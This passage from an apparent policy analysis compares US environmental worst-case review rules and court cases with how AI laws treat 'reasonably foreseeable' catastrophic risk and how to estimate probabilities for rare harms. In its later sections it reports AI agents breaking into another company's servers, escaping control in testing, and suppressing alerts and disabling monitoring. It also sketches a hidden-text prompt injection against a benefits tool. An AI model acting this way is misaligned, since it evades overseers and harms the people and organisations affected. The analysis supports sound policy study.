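He also distinguished two meanings of "remote". Noise on an uninhabited island is remote in the sense that it bothers nobody, so an agency can sensibly ignore it. A reactor accident may be remote in the sense that it is unlikely, but that does not justify ignoring its consequences.

Yost saw little evidence that the rule was a burden. Fewer than 500 projects a year needed an impact statement, and only a small proportion of those fell under the rule. People filed 114 lawsuits under the Act in 1981, but courts published fewer than five decisions on worst-case analysis in the rule's first four years.

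CEQ withdrew the proposed guidance in February 1984. The dispute grew when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied the rule to herbicide spraying in Oregon's forests. Regulators had approved the herbicides, but nobody had established a safe dose. In *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984), the court required the agencies to assume in their worst case that the chemicals caused cancer before considering how likely this was. CEQ interpreted the decision as requiring agencies to develop scenarios with no credible basis.

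According to Masterman, CEQ summarized the complaints in six points. Critics said that imagining the worst possible case was an endless task, that experts in risk analysis did not support the method, and that agencies could not do it usefully. They also said that fanciful scenarios were of little value to officials, took resources from other studies, and conflicted with the "rule of reason", the common-sense standard courts used to judge impact statements.

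The complaint about limits is the most serious, because someone can nearly always make a scenario worse by adding another failure. The Galveston scenario had a limit, because a tanker cannot spill more oil than it carries. The Oregon herbicide programme had no such limit, which probably explains why the same rule seemed excessive there but sensible in Texas.

### The 1986 test

CEQ published its replacement rule in the Federal Register (1986). It had received 184 comments on its proposal, including 81 from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups, and most favoured a change. The new rule required an agency that could not obtain missing information to disclose this, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm using generally accepted scientific methods.

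Unlikely catastrophes stayed in the rule. Under the new wording, "reasonably foreseeable" impacts include those with catastrophic consequences "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that the analysis:

- "is supported by credible scientific evidence"
- "is not based on pure conjecture"
- "is within the rule of reason".

None of the three conditions sets a minimum probability, so a one-in-a-million accident could qualify if good evidence showed how it might happen. A higher probability would not make up for an analysis that nobody could support.

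| | 1978 rule | 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency analyses | The worst case, within a range of outcomes | Reasonably foreseeable harm, including unlikely catastrophes that pass the test |
| Evidence | Reasonable projections from known facts | Credible scientific evidence and generally accepted methods |
| Probability | The agency must indicate it | The agency may state it |
| Weighing the project against the risk | While preparing the impact statement | After finishing it |

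The new test was less restrictive than it looks. CEQ took "credible" to mean "capable of being believed", and "scientific" to cover any disciplined study, including economics and history. Agencies had to report responsible opposing views that met the same standard, as well as their own. CEQ also refused to prescribe risk assessment or any other single method, because scientific advances might soon make it outdated.

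Commenters disagreed about whether the rule applied only when there was credible evidence. CEQ answered that missing information triggered the duty, and that credibility was the standard for the evidence an agency then used. This distinction is hard to maintain, because if an agency finds no credible evidence for a catastrophe, the catastrophe does not count as reasonably foreseeable, and the agency may conclude that it has no relevant gap to disclose. The test could therefore exclude a danger because nobody had studied it.

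### A ski resort at the Supreme Court

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after 1986. It reasoned that the old rule only restated what courts already required, so CEQ could not abolish the duty. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

The case concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The Forest Service estimated that the herd might shrink by 15%, while the state's game department warned that the loss could exceed 50%. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Service could not assess the effect properly, it had to analyse the worst case. The Supreme Court disagreed, finding that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis and that CEQ had good reasons for changing its rule.

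The justices still accepted that the 1986 rule kept "the duty to describe the consequences of a remote, but potentially severe impact". After describing them, an agency was largely free to decide what to do. The Act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could have approved the resort even if it expected every deer in the herd to die.

Five weeks before the ruling, the supertanker *Exxon Valdez* struck a reef in Alaska and spilled more than ten million gallons of oil. A law journal note, *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* (1989), argues that agencies wanted to get rid of the old rule because it succeeded in making their favourite projects look bad in public and in court. This may be partly true, but it is an inference about motives, and the herbicide decisions gave CEQ its own reason to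 drop the rule.

The note also repeats Exxon's claim that the spill was the first in 9,000 tanker passages through the sound. At that rate, a terminal with 500 passages a year would average about 1.7 such spills over 30 years (500 × 30 ÷ 9,000). One accident is a poor basis for a rate, but the calculation shows how much calling a spill "remote" depends on whether the assessor considers a single trip or the life of the port.

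### Nuclear accidents and terrorism

For years American nuclear regulators refused to consider the most severe reactor accidents, known as Class 9, in their environmental reviews because they thought such accidents were too improbable. Courts gave the regulators some support. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), a federal appeals court held that agencies must consider probabilities as well as consequences, and that some events are so improbable that they deserve almost no consideration.

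The Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. Yost describes it as a Class 9 accident, though it killed nobody. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to require consideration of such accidents. The regulators had extensive technical expertise but changed their policy only after an accident, which is a poor sign for any assessment that lets the assessor dismiss a risk as too unlikely to examine.

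Terrorism raised a harder problem because an attack depends on someone's decision, so nobody can calculate its probability from equipment failure rates. Two appeals courts reached opposite conclusions.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to examine the environmental effects of a terrorist attack on a planned spent fuel store at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC argued that an attack was too far removed from its licensing decision, that the risk could not be quantified, that the National Environmental Policy Act did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public process was unsuitable for security secrets. The court rejected all four arguments. It reasoned that the NRC could not reasonably call attacks too speculative to consider when it was already spending heavily on protection against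 them. Neither the lack of a precise probability nor the need for secrecy removed the NRC's duty to do the analysis, though secrecy might limit what it published. The NRC then wrote a supplementary assessment, which found that an attack would have no significant environmental effect.

*New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC* (2009) concerned the renewal of the ageing Oyster Creek reactor's licence. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, held that the NRC did not have to analyse an attack with an aircraft. It found no reasonably close causal link between renewing the licence and the damage from such an attack, because the damage would require an intervening act by terrorists and the NRC does not control the airspace. The court added that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and sabotage in general terms, and that New Jersey had not shown that an aircraft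 attack would have different effects.

One case involved a new storage site and the other an existing reactor, but the courts also disagreed about principle. The Ninth Circuit treated an attack mainly as an uncertain harm that the NRC had to examine, while the Third Circuit treated it as someone else's act, which meant that even a probable attack could fall outside an assessment. The 1986 test would not settle this disagreement, because credible evidence that an attack could happen does not establish that a licence would be a legal cause of it.

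### The rules since 2023

Congress amended the Act in June 2023. Impact statements now cover the "reasonably foreseeable" environmental effects of a project, a phrase that previously came from regulations and court decisions. The amendments do not explain how the phrase applies to unlikely catastrophes. They also limit most statements to 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and normally give agencies two years to finish. These limits give an agency another reason to leave out a risk it considers remote, even though it can describe a disaster in a few pages.

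The 1986 test survived until 2025, when President Trump revoked Carter's order in January and CEQ withdrew its regulations, effective that April. Congress had never given CEQ the power to make binding rules, as Aagaard (2012) pointed out in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, so the duty to consider unlikely catastrophes had always depended heavily on a presidential order. Agencies now follow the Act and their own procedures, which can keep the three conditions or drop them. Older court decisions still require reasonable forecasting, but they are much less specific than the 1986 test.

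In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had found that the impact statement did not adequately analyse the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an agency need not analyse the effects of separate projects, and that courts should accept its choices about how deeply to analyse effects if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness".

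A supertanker spill would still be an effect of the port itself, so *Seven County* does not rule out a case like Galveston. But a judge today would be less likely to overrule the Corps for deciding that a model of an average spill was enough.

### Usefulness, delay and litigation

The 1978 rule led the courts to demand information that agencies would otherwise have left out. It is much less clear whether that information prevented any harm. Neither Yost nor Masterman compared projects that had worst-case analyses with similar projects that did not, and if a better design had averted a disaster, there would be little evidence of it.

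The rule caused some delay. The Corps issued the Galveston permits in July 1980, and more than two years later the appeals court told it to rewrite the impact statement if it wanted to proceed. The Ninth Circuit stopped herbicide programmes until agencies had done the required analysis. But in several of the Ninth Circuit decisions that Masterman lists, the court accepted an agency's worst-case analysis or agreed that it did not need one. Together with Yost's figures, these cases suggest that the rule was a serious burden in a few disputes and irrelevant to most projects.

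Removing the worst-case analysis requirement in 1986 did not bring much consistency either. Weiss (1988), in *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, supported the change but doubted that it would improve practice by itself. Aagaard found 25 years later that agencies still dealt with uncertainty case by case and that courts treated it erratically.

By then the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the Fukushima meltdowns of 2011 had prompted calls to bring the old rule back. Aagaard opposed this for three reasons. It is often unclear which scenario is the worst, uncertainty is too common in environmental planning for one rule to cover it all, and a worst-case requirement would encourage the two sides to fight over the choice of scenario instead of planning for a range of outcomes. He preferred that agencies explain how each important uncertainty affects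 their decision. That standard is sensible, but an agency that has already made up its mind could easily say that no uncertainty affects its decision.

Deepwater Horizon also exposed a limit of both versions of the rule, which applied only to full impact statements. Regulators had exempted BP's well from a detailed environmental review of its own, so even a strict worst-case rule would not have covered it. Canada's questionnaire has a similar weakness, since no outside reviewer examines a project that scores at Level I.

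### Where the comparison with AI fails

Because the Galveston project had a specific location, the Corps could find out the depth of the channel, the direction of the tides, which fish bred in the bay and how much oil a ship could hold. Even a speculative analysis had these facts to start from. A general-purpose model can run in thousands of organisations at once, and its worst case has no known limit comparable to a ship's capacity. The systems a deployer connects to its tool are more like the Galveston case, because the official can find out how many households depend on payments that her tool could stop. The environmental precedent therefore supports questions about the tool's permissions much better than questions about a stranger using the model to build a weapon.

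The city-owned utility and the private company behind the Galveston port also could not start building until a separate federal agency had assessed the project and issued permits. An AI developer, by contrast, assesses its own product, and under the EU's rules it can release a model without waiting for approval. Public agencies are not always neutral, since the Bureau of Land Management was defending its own spraying programme in the herbicide cases. But the agencies had to circulate drafts for comment, which let Washington's game department challenge the Forest Service's estimate for the deer. When a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a weapon, it can't publish the most dangerous details, so outsiders would have less to challenge.

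The deadline for a worst-case analysis is easier to set for a port than for an AI model. In *Village of False Pass v. Clark* (1984), as Masterman summarises it, the Ninth Circuit held that an agency must complete its worst-case analysis by the last decision at which it could still avoid the worst case. For Galveston, that would be before dredging and construction. For an AI model, it could be before training, internal tests or release, depending on the danger. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot later withdraw every copy.

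Finally, the environmental rule depended on people who could sue. The Corps thought its 24-hour model was good enough and the trial judge agreed, but the Sierra Club could appeal, and a higher court could order the Corps to do more. The deployer assessments in Canada and the EU mostly end with publication or a notice to a regulator, and neither the Canadian directive nor Article 27 gives outsiders a specific right to seek a court order for a better assessment. Reisman and colleagues wanted such a right. Without it, the organisation that wants to use the system also decides which dangers to dismiss as conjecture.

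## When an AI risk is reasonably foreseeable

American environmental agencies had to consider an unlikely catastrophe only if it was "reasonably foreseeable", and legislators have since put that phrase, or one close to it, into several AI laws. The phrase limits which harms an assessor has to consider. Without some limit, an official assessing a benefits system could never finish the assessment, and readers would struggle to find harms such as wrongly refused claims among the far-fetched ones.

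Limiting an assessment to reasonably foreseeable risks can also excuse an assessor from looking for them. A company that tests whether its agents can reach the internet may find a risk it then has to deal with, which gives it a reason not to test. The word "reasonably" is supposed to prevent this by covering risks that a sensible assessor would have foreseen, even if this one did not. But someone outside the organisation has to apply that standard, and when organisations assess themselves, this may happen only after the harm.

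### Three meanings of "foreseeable"

Suppose a fraudster uses white text on the white page of a medical letter to hide an instruction for the benefits tool to approve the claim. This kind of attack is foreseeable, because anyone who knows how these tools read documents can explain how it would lead to a wrong payment. Whether it is probable enough to count as reasonably foreseeable depends on how many fraudsters are likely to try it, and an office might consider the chance too small to address. An assessor who has spent 20 years on disability claims but has never heard of the technique may also be unable to foresee it.

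Whether the biological weapon is reasonably foreseeable depends on which meaning is used. People have described the danger in detail, so it is foreseeable in kind, but nobody has a reliable probability for it. The official has read about it but could not explain how the model would help. She could therefore honestly defend either including the risk or writing "not reasonably foreseeable" by picking the meaning that suited her.

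AI laws rarely specify which meaning they use, so some of the answers below are inferences from the wording.

| Provision | Harm covered | Whose foresight counts | Does low probability defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights from a high-risk system | The system's provider | Not by itself |
| EU AI Act, definition of systemic risk | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Unstated; in practice the developer's, then the Commission's | Not by itself |
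| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes above fixed thresholds | Unstated; in practice the developer's first | Possibly, through the word "material" |
| Colorado's 2024 act, now repealed | Algorithmic discrimination | The developer's and the deployer's | Unstated; probably part of judging reasonable care |

### The provider's duties under Article 9

Under the current text of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider's duty therefore extends to risks it has not discovered, if they are reasonably foreseeable.

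This exercise includes low-probability risks. The Act's definition of risk, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, combines probability and severity, so an unlikely disaster can still be a substantial risk. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

The AI Act defines misuse fairly broadly, as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 counts only the readily predictable behaviour of intended users, which excludes a fraudster with a doctored letter. The Act's definition can cover the fraudster, as well as two AI agents that pass each other instructions nobody approved.

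An agent that goes too far while doing its assigned job fits the idea of misuse less well. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models in the Hugging Face attack to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. If a high-risk system behaved like this, the risk would arise from its intended use, so its provider could not dismiss the behaviour as misuse by a customer and would have to look for the risk from the start.

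The Act is unclear about whether providers must mitigate the risks of foreseeable misuse, though the better reading is that they must. One clause requires measures against the risks of intended use and does not mention misuse. But a later paragraph covers all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, and the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, which reproduces one of the Act's explanatory notes, includes foreseeable misuse among the risks to be mitigated.

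Article 9 also has a much tighter limit than foreseeability. It covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving customers adequate technical information. The software firm behind the benefits tool can block unrelated questions about biology, so it could not ignore the risk of a caseworker using the tool to ask them. The firm can do nothing about a stranger who reaches the same model through another product, so Article 9 does not cover that danger, however foreseeable it becomes.

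Article 9 also requires the provider to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", based on data it collects after launch. This clause is not limited to foreseeable risks, so the assessment can include a danger that nobody predicted, but only once the system is in use and has produced some sign of it.

### Foreseeability in the definition of systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society. It does not state who must foresee them. The developer makes the assessment, but the Commission can challenge it, so a developer's failure to imagine a harm would not prove that the harm was unforeseeable. The legislators also gave examples, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its *Recital 110* page. They include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors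 and serious consequences for public health. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that harms of these kinds were unforeseeable.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the definition is too narrow because it covers only risks specific to the most advanced models. They compare definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and find four recurring features: large scale, collective harm, possible irreversibility, and complexity that makes the outcome partly unpredictable. If failures spread between connected systems in ways nobody can fully predict, a rule limited to foreseeable effects may miss some of the harm it is meant to prevent.

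A low-probability AI risk is easier to classify as foreseeable if "foreseeable" refers to the kind of harm. Bank regulators cannot predict which bank will fail first, but they can foresee that one failure may cause others. A developer could likewise foresee that thousands of offices relying on one model might fail together, without knowing what would cause the failure.

### California's and Colorado's wording

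According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the state's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. That work includes developing, storing and deploying the model. The definition uses "foreseeable" rather than "reasonably foreseeable", though a court might well read the two phrases the same way.

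"Material" is the harder word to interpret. A developer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance is immaterial. The state could answer that any real chance of killing thousands of people is material, because the size of the harm also matters. The definition sets no probability threshold that would settle the dispute. The second use of the word is clearer because it concerns how much the model contributes to the disaster, not how likely the disaster is.

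New York's RAISE Act began with a stricter test. Before the governor signed the bill, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* described it as requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording would have excluded most tail risks, however well understood, because their probability is low. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's.

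Colorado's 2024 AI act applied foreseeability to a more familiar harm, algorithmic discrimination. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid such discrimination and to notify the attorney general when it was "known or reasonably foreseeable", according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The standard suits discrimination well because a company can compare refusal rates between groups before launch and has years of evidence from similar tools. All three meanings of "foreseeable" will therefore often give the same answer.

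Colorado's duty of care never took effect, so its effects are untested. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from January 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, it keeps duties on disclosure and record-keeping but drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Critics had argued that the old obligations would stifle innovation. The legislature dropped a foreseeability duty even though it covered only well-documented harm, which suggests that extending such a duty to catastrophes may be politically difficult.

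### Whether the standard excludes speculative AI risks

A developer's lawyer could make a respectable case that catastrophic AI risks are not reasonably foreseeable. No AI system has caused mass death. Experts disagree about whether some of the scenarios are possible, and nobody can give a probability that others would accept. If describing a harm were enough to make it foreseeable, the standard would exclude nothing, and every assessment would have to include the same discussion of the end of civilisation. Many scenarios also depend on a criminal's decision, which at least one American appeals court has treated as a reason to leave an attack out of an assessment.

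The argument that catastrophic AI risks are too speculative to assess was stronger when the only evidence was scenarios. Governments now receive expert reports that explain, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to large-scale harm. Developers publish their own risk assessments, and several have added safeguards against helping novices build weapons. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar defence when nuclear regulators called terrorism too speculative to assess while spending heavily on protection against it. A developer that pays a team to test for biological dangers has much the same difficulty in calling those dangers too speculative to assess.

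The reply is limited because an expert report can show that a kind of harm is foreseeable without making its probability any clearer. The reply also applies more strongly to some assessors than to others. OpenAI can hardly claim not to know its own test results, but a benefits office might reasonably not have read them.

In November 2026, California's attorney general took the argument about incidents to court by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years and ignored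 obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

The ten years of warnings help to show that this kind of attack was foreseeable, and the signs of escape help to show that it was foreseeable to OpenAI in particular. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If many of those incidents happened before July, the attack was not especially unlikely, but the total can't establish that because it doesn't include dates.

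Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This response objects to unfair treatment but does not dispute that the attack was foreseeable. If anything, it would make it harder for OpenAI to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The state's claims are still allegations, though, and it has the benefit of hindsight. An assessor in May would have had to pick this danger out from many others that never happened.

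The suit also shows how candour can count against a company. If its warnings become evidence that it foresaw the harm, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them. To make companies less wary of reporting incidents, the EU's Code of Practice has signatories recognise that doing so "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The clause does not cover warnings that a company publishes before anything has gone wrong.

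### The 1986 test applied to three AI risks

The American environmental test of 1986 is more useful here than the word "foreseeable" alone because it distinguishes unlikely harms from unsupported ones. It required credible scientific evidence rather than conjecture and set no minimum probability. No AI law has adopted it, so the results below are judgements about how it would apply to disasters that kill large numbers of people.

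An **AI-aided cyberattack** is the risk that most easily qualifies as reasonably foreseeable. Criminals and state-sponsored groups already use AI in their operations, and in 2026 AI agents broke into companies without anyone telling them to. It remains uncertain whether an attacker who enters a network could disable an essential service for long enough to kill people. Engineers can study that question for a particular hospital or power grid using its backups and repair times, so the analysis would start from facts, as it did with the tides in Galveston Bay. A developer should include the risk in its assessment, and so should a deployer whose tool can reach an essential service. Including a scenario in which every grid in the world fails at once would require much more evidence than these incidents provide.

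Evidence on AI-aided biological weapons is incomplete because researchers cannot lawfully test the whole path to a weapon. They can test what models know and how much the models help with harmless stand-in tasks. The 1986 rule allowed for such gaps if the agency disclosed them and summarised the credible evidence on both sides. A developer can do the same, so the risk counts as reasonably foreseeable for the developer, even though the size of the model's contribution remains unknown.

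The evidence is just as credible for the benefits office, but buying the tool would not cause the attack, so the official can leave it out. She should not call the attack unforeseeable, because a reader might conclude that nobody needs to assess it.

Whether loss of control is reasonably foreseeable depends on how extreme the scenario is. Agents have already acted outside their developers' limits. According to Boone's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This is good evidence for a scenario in which agents escape supervision for weeks and attack essential services before anyone stops them. A developer of the most capable models should have to analyse that scenario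 and report the views of experts who think it implausible.

A permanent loss of control that ends in human extinction is not yet reasonably foreseeable as a complete scenario. Evidence supports the early steps, but an assessor would have to invent most of the later ones, such as how the systems would resist every attempt to shut them down over many years. This does not show that extinction is impossible or even very improbable. The developer should analyse the path as far as the evidence goes and state where the evidence stops. For a benefits tool that only drafts letters, even the early steps would be mostly conjecture. If the tool can also run code and reach other networks, the benefits office has specific capabilities to examine.

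### Two ways round the standard in the EU Code

A test based on evidence still misses dangers that nobody has studied. Two provisions in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models reduce this problem for the developers that signed it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists four risks that a signatory must assess, whatever other risks it identifies itself. The drafters have already treated these risks as foreseeable, so a developer cannot leave loss of control out of its assessment by calling it speculative. The developer can still conclude, after testing, that its own model poses little risk of this kind.

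A fixed list is crude and can go out of date. A new kind of danger would have to be found through the ordinary search until someone revised the Code. The experts who led the drafting wanted regular reviews, for example every two years, and emergency updates in very rare cases.

The other provision is a recital on the precautionary principle, the idea that incomplete evidence of a serious danger does not justify ignoring it. The European Commission's Code gives the principle an "important role" where scientific data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. In practice, this means only that developers should take account of current trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify risks.

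Suppose the share of a country's benefits offices that rely on one model has grown from 10% to 20% to 40% over three years. A failure today would leave most offices working, and there is no record of what happens when nearly all of them stop. One more doubling would bring the share to 80%. Under the recital, the developer should consider the risk of a shared failure now, before any data on it exist. It might still decide that the risk is not "systemic", because the Act covers only risks specific to the most advanced models, and offices can become dependent on a fairly ordinary one. Hacker and colleagues object to this narrow scope.

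The recital is also weaker than one of the Code's numbered commitments. It guides how to read the commitments but does not forbid a release or set a standard of proof. Another recital requires scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk, which should stop precaution from justifying endless study of every imaginable disaster. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* finds both precaution and proportionality behind the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and proposes matching the strictness of each requirement to how severe and how uncertain a risk is. Uncertainty about a tail risk would then be a reason for more care, whereas under a foreseeability standard it tends to be a reason to stop assessing the risk.

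Even the Code relies on foreseeability when setting out when a developer can skip independent outside testing for a particular risk. The exemption applies if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed. The developer must not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model. Its benchmark scores must also be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk, and there must be no known differences that would make it more dangerous. The AI Office can check the scores, but the developer judges whether there are new scenarios, so a company that fails to imagine a new danger may also avoid the outside testers who could have found it.

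## Estimating probabilities for harms that have never happened

A catastrophe can be reasonably foreseeable even if nobody knows how likely it is. But decisions about how much to spend on a precaution, or whether a model is safe enough to release, depend at least roughly on that probability. The benefits office can count past wrong refusals, but there are no past cases to count for a disaster that has never happened.

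### What a clean record shows

A count of zero still contains some information. Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of getting through all of them without the event is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the rule of three. It is a ceiling, and the true probability may be far below it.

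Suppose 200 offices have each used the same benefits tool for a year, and none has had a mass failure of payments. The upper bound on the probability of such a failure is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5% per office per year. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require 3 million office-years without a failure, which would take 10,000 offices 300 years.

Observing more offices doesn't add trials for a worldwide catastrophe, because there is only one world and each year counts as one trial. Large numbers of people have used general-purpose models for about four years, which gives about four trials. The 3/n shortcut is too inaccurate for so few, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they have to base a lower estimate on evidence other than this record.

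The calculation also assumes that the trials are alike and independent. If the developer replaced the tool's model halfway through the year, only 100 of the 200 office-years cover the current model, and the bound doubles to 3%. The older record may not predict a more capable model's behavior well, especially if the offices have also given it new permissions. If one hidden flaw would stop payments everywhere at once, the 200 offices are closer to one trial than to 200.

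Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks. But for most of those years attackers had weaker AI models or none, so the bound describes the risk before AI better than the effect of the next model.

### The case against using these probabilities

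Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which they think works for AI extinction risk.

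An inductive estimate relies on similar past cases, as when an insurer predicts one driver's accidents from those of other drivers in the same city. To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these cases helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they would lose control of it.

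A deductive estimate relies on a trustworthy model of how the world works. Asteroids are the exception among extinction risks in having one, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often larger ones should occur. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and government, and nobody has a comparable model of those.

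That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022 and Karger and colleagues reported in 2023. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with very good forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100:

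| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of about eight, and few people changed their minds, according to the tournament's report. These figures are four years old, but they show how far apart well-informed people can remain after discussing the same evidence at length.

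Narayanan and Kapoor show why people can't use track records, as they normally would, to decide which forecaster to trust on tail risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never reports less than 1%, so she exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, someone would have to compare about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. The forecasters differ only on events that almost never happen, so the exaggeration barely affects her score. Underestimating a risk can hurt a score far more, because under the first rule a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure therefore has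 a reason to report the higher end of her range.

This argument is convincing about extinction, but it doesn't rule out every use of probability in an assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these forecasts in public policy, and accept that companies may find them helpful. They also support forecasts of milestones in AI progress, where a forecaster can build a track record. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026, which are evidence about the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario, though not about how one would end.

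Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to the decision not to act. A government that leaves AI development alone because the risk is unproven is treating the probability as low enough to ignore. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned of a possible disaster without large statistical trials to support them. According to the paper, there is "no alternative to working with these rough materials" when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should choose policies that help across a wide range of probabilities. A benefits office can take some precautions of this kind, such as removing permissions its tool doesn't need.

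### A newer survey of experts

Researchers have since tried to collect expert opinion more systematically. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons before revising their own. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. If organisations and governments took no extra measures, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Even with practical safeguards, the panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance.

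This doesn't mean experts have become more worried since the tournament, which was about human extinction by 2100. Here a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A $100 billion loss is much less extreme than a million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to imagine.

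The answers are also hard to combine. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be:

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 0.71

Few participants can have meant that a catastrophe was more likely than not even with safeguards. The categories overlap, so one disaster could count several times. For example, a model that helps someone design a weapon belongs in at least two categories. But an official who copied a single 5% figure into an assessment would still be using a number that makes little sense beside the other 23.

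The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It measures uncertainty about the panel's average, so a larger panel would narrow it even if no one learned more about the danger. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. The study is more useful for setting priorities than for estimating probabilities. The panel put weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for addressing AI risks to general-purpose developers and governance bodies, not to users.

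### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the chance of accidents too rare to count. They use probabilistic risk assessment, which divides a catastrophic failure into smaller events and gives each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Engineers use fault trees to work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees to work out what could follow an initial failure, such as a loss of coolant, depending on whether each safeguard works.

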